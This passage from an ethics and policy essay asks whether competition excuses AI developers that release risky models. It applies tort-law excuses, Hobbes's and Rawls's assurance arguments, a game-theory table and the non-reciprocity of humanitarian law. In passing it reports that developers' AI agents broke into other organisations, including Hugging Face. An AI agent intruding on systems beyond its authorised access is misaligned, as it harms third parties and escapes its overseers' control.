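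Another question is who checks the estimate. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and another senior official decide whether the assessment is adequate, and the board and the Trust must also approve it if marginal risk plays a major role. The policy requires outside reviewers to publish their views in some cases, but it gives them no power to stop a release. The public might accept that a release could make them safer and still want someone other than the developer to decide whether it would.

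## Whether competition excuses a developer that would rather slow down

Suppose a chief executive releases a model that she admits is too dangerous to release. She says she had no real choice, because a company that stops to fix its models while its rivals carry on will soon lose all its customers and researchers. She concedes that nothing her rivals are doing makes the release permissible, but says people should not hold her to account for it.

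Fletcher distinguishes justifications, which depend on whether the benefits of a risk were worth the possible harm, whoever took it, from excuses, which depend on how much choice the person had. When a court accepts that a man killed in self-defence, it recognises a right to use force that anyone else under attack will also have, but when it acquits a man because he was insane, it gives nobody a right to kill.

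An excuse for one release would not make the next one permissible, and a rival could not cite it as a precedent. This limits how much competition can excuse. Developers all face competition all the time, so if competition alone were an excuse, it would cover every release by every developer, which would amount to permission.

An excuse usually spares a person from paying damages. In *Weaver v. Ward* (1616), the English judges imagined someone seizing a man's hand and using it to hit a third person. The man whose hand was seized did no more to cause the blow than a passer-by did, so Fletcher sees no fair reason to make him pay instead of the passer-by. Fletcher recognises two excuses of this kind, compulsion and unavoidable ignorance, and traces both to Aristotle.

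### The cab driver and the gunman

His main example of compulsion is *Cordas v. Peerless Transportation Co.*, a 1941 New York case. According to Casebriefs' *Cordas v. Peerless Transp. Co*, an armed robber fleeing his victim got into a taxi and demanded that the driver take him away. The driver jumped out of the moving cab, which ran onto the pavement. According to Studybuddy Pro's *Cordas v. Peerless Transportation Co*, the cab injured a woman named Cordas and her two infant children, and she sued the cab company.

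Fletcher thinks the driver was not justified in jumping from the car, because there was a crowd of pedestrians nearby and he endangered more lives than he saved. The court still excused him, and few people would demand that a man stay in a car with a gun pointed at him.

American courts call this the emergency doctrine. Lippman (2011), writing for New York's highest court in *Lifson v City of Syracuse*, explained that it covers someone who faces a sudden and unexpected event that leaves little or no time for thought, provided that he did not create the emergency. New York judges ask whether he acted reasonably in the circumstances. Fletcher thinks this wording hides a personal excuse, since the doctrine also protects people who make the wrong choice.

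Commercial rivals, like the gunman, make the safe choice harmful to whoever makes it. But the driver stood to lose his life, while a developer stands to lose money, staff and influence. Bankruptcy is a serious loss, but few people would excuse a haulage company that avoided it by sending out lorries with unrepaired brakes, even if its rivals did the same.

The driver also had seconds to decide, whereas a developer trains a model over months and can reconsider at many points. A rival's surprise release might explain a bad decision made that night, but not a plan that the board approved in the spring and the company carried out in the autumn.

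The *Lifson* case shows how strictly some judges apply the requirement of surprise. A driver named Klink was turning west at about four o'clock on a February afternoon when the sun blinded him, and he hit and killed a pedestrian, Irene Lifson. The trial judge told the jury about the emergency doctrine, and the jury cleared Klink, putting 85% of the fault on Lifson and 15% on the city. The higher court reversed the judgment for Klink by five votes to two, because a driver heading west near sunset should expect the sun in his eyes.

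The two dissenting judges pointed out that people can foresee an event in general and still be surprised when it happens. A firefighter knows that alarms will ring, but each alarm is sudden. A developer might make the same argument, since it knows that rivals will release better models but not on which day. The dissent is persuasive about sun glare, but its argument helps only someone who has to react at once, and a developer rarely has to.

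Whether developers created their own emergency is harder to decide. The cab driver chose a job in which robbery is a known hazard, but that choice did not create the robbery. Similarly, founding an AI company does not by itself create a race, but speeding the race up can help create the emergency. New York Appellate Digest's *Emergency Doctrine Does Not Apply Where Party Invoking It Contributed to the Creation of the Emergency* (2014) summarises a case in which a driver slowed down without signalling properly and another vehicle hit him from behind. He could not use the doctrine because he had helped to cause the emergency.

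Each leading developer's releases add to the pressure that the other developers complain of, which weakens its own claim that competition forced it to move fast. A small company that only follows the leaders has done less to create the pressure, so it has a better excuse in this respect. But it still has months to think, unlike someone acting under an immediate threat.

Under an old English common law rule that Fletcher mentions, a man who killed to save his own life in a fight could be excused only if he had first retreated "to the wall", meaning as far as he safely could, and had no other way to survive. A developer that says it was compelled by competition should likewise have to show what it tried first, such as withholding the most dangerous capability, selling its existing models for longer, or asking its investors for more time.

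The excuse fits people better than companies. Fletcher says excuses can express compassion for human failings under stress. A company with a board and a legal department does not panic, but an engineer might if her manager ordered her at midnight to skip a test and her right to stay in the country depended on her job. She could have a good excuse for skipping the test even if the company that put her in that position had none.

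### Ignorance after a warning

The man who honked his horn in the fog and drew a tug aground had the excuse of unavoidable ignorance, because nobody could fairly expect him to know about a private signal. Some courts have also excused owners who had no reason to think their vicious dogs were dangerous.

Frontier developers can hardly claim ignorance of the general danger of their work. OpenAI has rated its models Critical for cyberattacks, and Anthropic has told investors that its technology could pose existential risks. Fletcher notes that people who blast rock or dust crops can seldom plead compulsion or ignorance, since they usually choose the activity freely and know its characteristic risks.

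One of the blasting cases, however, could give developers a limited defense. In *Madsen v. East Jordan Irrigation Co.* (1942), explosions frightened mother mink on a farm into killing 230 of their young. The Utah Supreme Court rejected the farmer's claim because the company, though it knew blasting was dangerous, could not have anticipated this kind of harm. A developer that had warned of cyberattacks and biological weapons could make the same argument if its model caused harm in a way nobody had imagined.

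How far the excuse reaches depends on how narrowly one describes the harm. Hurd found the same difficulty in sorting risks into types. The farmer could have said that explosions obviously frighten animals. But new information settles some cases. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations, neither they nor any rival that read the news had that excuse for later break-ins of the same kind.

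A developer might also plead that nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is. In *Brown v. Kendall*, the case about the fighting dogs, Kendall raised his stick and hit Brown in the eye. He may not have known exactly where Brown was standing, but he presumably knew that Brown was close. Fletcher observes that his ignorance may look excusable if one considers only the moment when he raised the stick. It looks different if one considers the whole attempt to separate the dogs, because Kendall chose to swing a stick near a man whose position he wasn't following. A developer that knows it can't predict what its model will do is in much the same position.

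Although a warning destroys the excuse, companies have less reason to stay silent than it may seem, because the excuse depends on what they could have found out as well as on what they knew. A developer that avoids studying its models so that it has nothing to report could have avoided its ignorance.

### Duties that depend on other people

The chief executive could make the stronger claim that she needs no excuse, because nobody has a duty to hold back while everyone else presses ahead.

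Thomas Hobbes gave the classic argument for this kind of excuse in chapter 15 of *Leviathan* (1651). He thought that reason requires people to keep their agreements and live peaceably, but that they must act on these rules only where they have some security that others will too. Someone who is modest and keeps his promises where nobody else does will "make himself a prey to others". Hobbes did not excuse people who lack this security entirely, because he thought they must still want the rules to take effect. He also thought that anyone who has security and still breaks the rules is seeking war.

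In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described a milder version of the difficulty as a problem of assurance. People may be willing to do their share but hold back because they doubt that others will do theirs. A public rule with penalties can solve this, even if the authorities rarely impose them, because it gives each person a reason to trust the rest.

Suppose developers A and B can each be careful or rush. These invented figures are in billions of dollars a year:

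| What the developers do | Gain to A | Gain to B | Harm to the public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both are careful | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| A is careful and B rushes | 0 | 7 | 20 |
| A rushes and B is careful | 7 | 0 | 20 |
| Both rush | 4 | 4 | 40 |

The two neighbours with guard dogs each did better by keeping a dog whatever the other did. Here, each developer does best by doing the same as its rival. Let p be the chance, in A's estimate, that B will be careful. A can expect to gain 10p by being careful and 7p + 4(1 − p) by rushing, so being careful pays only if

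10p > 4 + 3p

or in other words if p is more than 4/7, about 57%. Two developers that would both prefer to be careful may therefore rush because neither trusts the other enough. An inspector who could tell each of them what the other was doing might be all they needed.

The excuse is plausible for what rivals owe one another. If two shops agree to close on Sundays and one starts opening, the other may open too, and the first can't complain. Likewise, if developers A and B agree not to train models above a certain size and B breaks the agreement, A no longer owes it to B to comply.

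But suppose the shops had agreed to stop pouring waste into a river. If one of them starts again, the other is still poisoning people downstream if it follows. Those people broke no agreement. In the table, if B is going to rush anyway, A gives up $4 billion by being careful and spares the public $20 billion. B has lost its right to A's restraint, but the public has done nothing to lose its own. (The displacement argument challenges the figures, by claiming that A's restraint would make B more dangerous.)

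Rawls's theory supports this distinction. He separates the obligations people take on by joining a fair arrangement from natural duties, such as the duty not to harm the innocent, which they owe to everyone whether or not they have agreed to anything. Hobbes gives the public less protection. Where there is no government and nobody is secure, he lets each person do whatever he judges necessary to survive, which could include harming bystanders. But developers have courts and police to protect them, and a company that loses a race is not left defenseless in the way he described.

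A limited form of the conditional claim does apply to risks imposed on the public. How much care a company owes depends partly on how much it would lose by taking that care, and a rival's carelessness can increase the loss. If a safety test delays a release by a month, the company loses more when a competitor is ready to take its customers. The larger loss could justify skipping a test that removes very little risk, but not one that removes a serious danger of mass death.

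### The comparison with the laws of war

States face the same question in war, where an army that obeys international humanitarian law, which limits how wars may be fought, may be fighting one that doesn't. According to the Ukrainian Red Cross' *The Principle of Non-Reciprocity in International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the duty to protect civilians, the wounded, the sick and prisoners of war is unconditional. In the Geneva Conventions of 1949, states agreed to respect the rules "in all circumstances". Under Rule 140 in the International Committee of the Red Cross' study of customary humanitarian law, the obligation to respect that law "does not depend on reciprocity."

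The rule against mistreating prisoners in reprisal has the same moral basis as the claim of the people downstream. A wounded prisoner has no control over how his government treats the prisoners it holds, so mistreating him punishes the wrong person. If soldiers accept this when their lives are at stake, a company that fears for its market share has less reason to reject it.

The comparison has limits. States negotiated these rules in detail and accepted them in advance, but no comparable agreement determines how fast anyone may develop AI. Reciprocity also has some place in the law of war. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross, reciprocity can affect whether a treaty applies between two states, but not whether they must respect a treaty that does apply.

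An army can obey humanitarian law and still fight to win, because the law forbids particular acts, not war itself. But a developer that slows down may be giving up the contest. The comparison with armies therefore supports unconditional duties to take specific precautions, such as keeping an agent still in testing off hospital computers, better than it supports an unconditional duty to stop building new models.

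Developers also have a weaker excuse than states at war because they have more ways to respond to a rival. The ICRC points out that a state injured by a violation in wartime lacks most of the usual ways of responding, since it is already fighting the state that injured it. A developer with a reckless rival can report it to a regulator, sue it if it causes damage, or ask legislators to restrain it. These methods may be slow, but a developer that has them can't say that copying its rival was the only response left.

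### What developers did in 2026

OpenAI's two-week training pause in August showed that one company can hold back alone for a short time. In September, OpenAI was still among the leaders with its model Astra.

That is modest evidence, because OpenAI paused the month after disclosing that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. At that point it had its reputation to protect and could expect trouble if it carried on as before.

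How long a company could hold back is partly a matter of arithmetic. If R is the money it can spend before it fails and m is what each month of delay costs it, then

months it can afford = R ÷ m

A developer with $20 billion to spend that loses $1 billion for each month of delay can afford to wait 20 months. If its safety team needs three months and the developer goes ahead without waiting, it has made a choice, even though waiting would have cost $3 billion. This estimate leaves out researchers who resign and customers who never return, so the developer could actually afford fewer than 20 months. But a developer that says competition leaves it no choice should be able to produce some estimate of this kind.

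Anthropic's decision in February to make its promise to pause conditional is weak evidence that competition makes unconditional promises impossible to keep. Anthropic became one of the leading developers while the earlier promise was in force, so making the promise did not ruin the company. It changed the policy without first trying a long pause, so nobody knows whether keeping the promise would have ruined it.

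Since then, Amodei, OpenAI's leaders and many employees of frontier developers have publicly called for some kind of restraint. Their statements suggest that at least some developers face an assurance problem and would accept a limit that also bound their rivals. But a company loses nothing by calling for restraint if it expects no agreement.

Amodei's view that the danger depends heavily on people's choices also makes it hard for him to argue that competition leaves his company no choice. He can still say that the choices are difficult.

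The White House accord provides part of what Rawls thought was necessary, since it shows that rivals can at least agree on a common text. But it has no penalties, sets no limit on speed and leaves out some rivals, so a careful company has little assurance that the others will slow down. A developer could fairly cite these gaps as a reason for not relying on its rivals, but they don't give it a reason to take less care than its position allows.

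### What an excused developer would still owe

Suppose a developer has a good excuse, but its model injures someone. The developer is small, did little to start the race, and would have failed within weeks if it had waited.

On Fletcher's account, the victim still has a right to compensation, although she can't enforce it against the developer. He says in a footnote that if making people pay for the nonreciprocal risks they impose would do too much economic damage, the just answer is to subsidise those people or compensate their victims from public funds, rather than leave the victims with nothing. This would give a developer that could not afford to pay a reason to ask for a public scheme, but not to ask courts to reject the claims.

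Hurd thinks Fletcher should not have allowed excuses at all. If you take someone's umbrella by an honest mistake, you still have to give it back. She argues that if the point of compensation is to undo an unfair gain, it doesn't matter how innocently someone got it. Fletcher could answer that his theory is about equal security, not gains. But her example is relevant to AI developers because they can profit from the act that does the harm, whereas the cab driver made no money by jumping. If a developer earns $3 billion from a release that does $5 billion of damage, compulsion might excuse it from paying the $5 billion, but it is hard to see why it should keep the $3 billion.

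The developer would also owe the public an honest account of what it did. The gun would not have excused the cab driver's silence if he had had time to shout a warning. A developer usually has time to tell people which dangers it has found and which precautions it left out, so that hospitals and other companies can protect themselves. It also holds most of the evidence for its excuse, including how long it could have waited and what else it tried. Without disclosure, outsiders could not tell whether it had no alternative or merely disliked the one it had.

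An excuse leaves the rule against imposing the risk in place, so the developer should also try not to need the excuse again. Hobbes held that people need not follow the rules when others don't, but must still want the rules to take effect. Rawls went further, holding that people have a duty to help set up just arrangements that don't yet exist, at least when this requires little sacrifice. For a developer, that means supporting a limit that also binds its rivals, accepting inspections that would show them it was complying, and slowing down once its rivals do. If it lobbies against such a limit, it can no longer say that only its rivals prevented it from slowing down.
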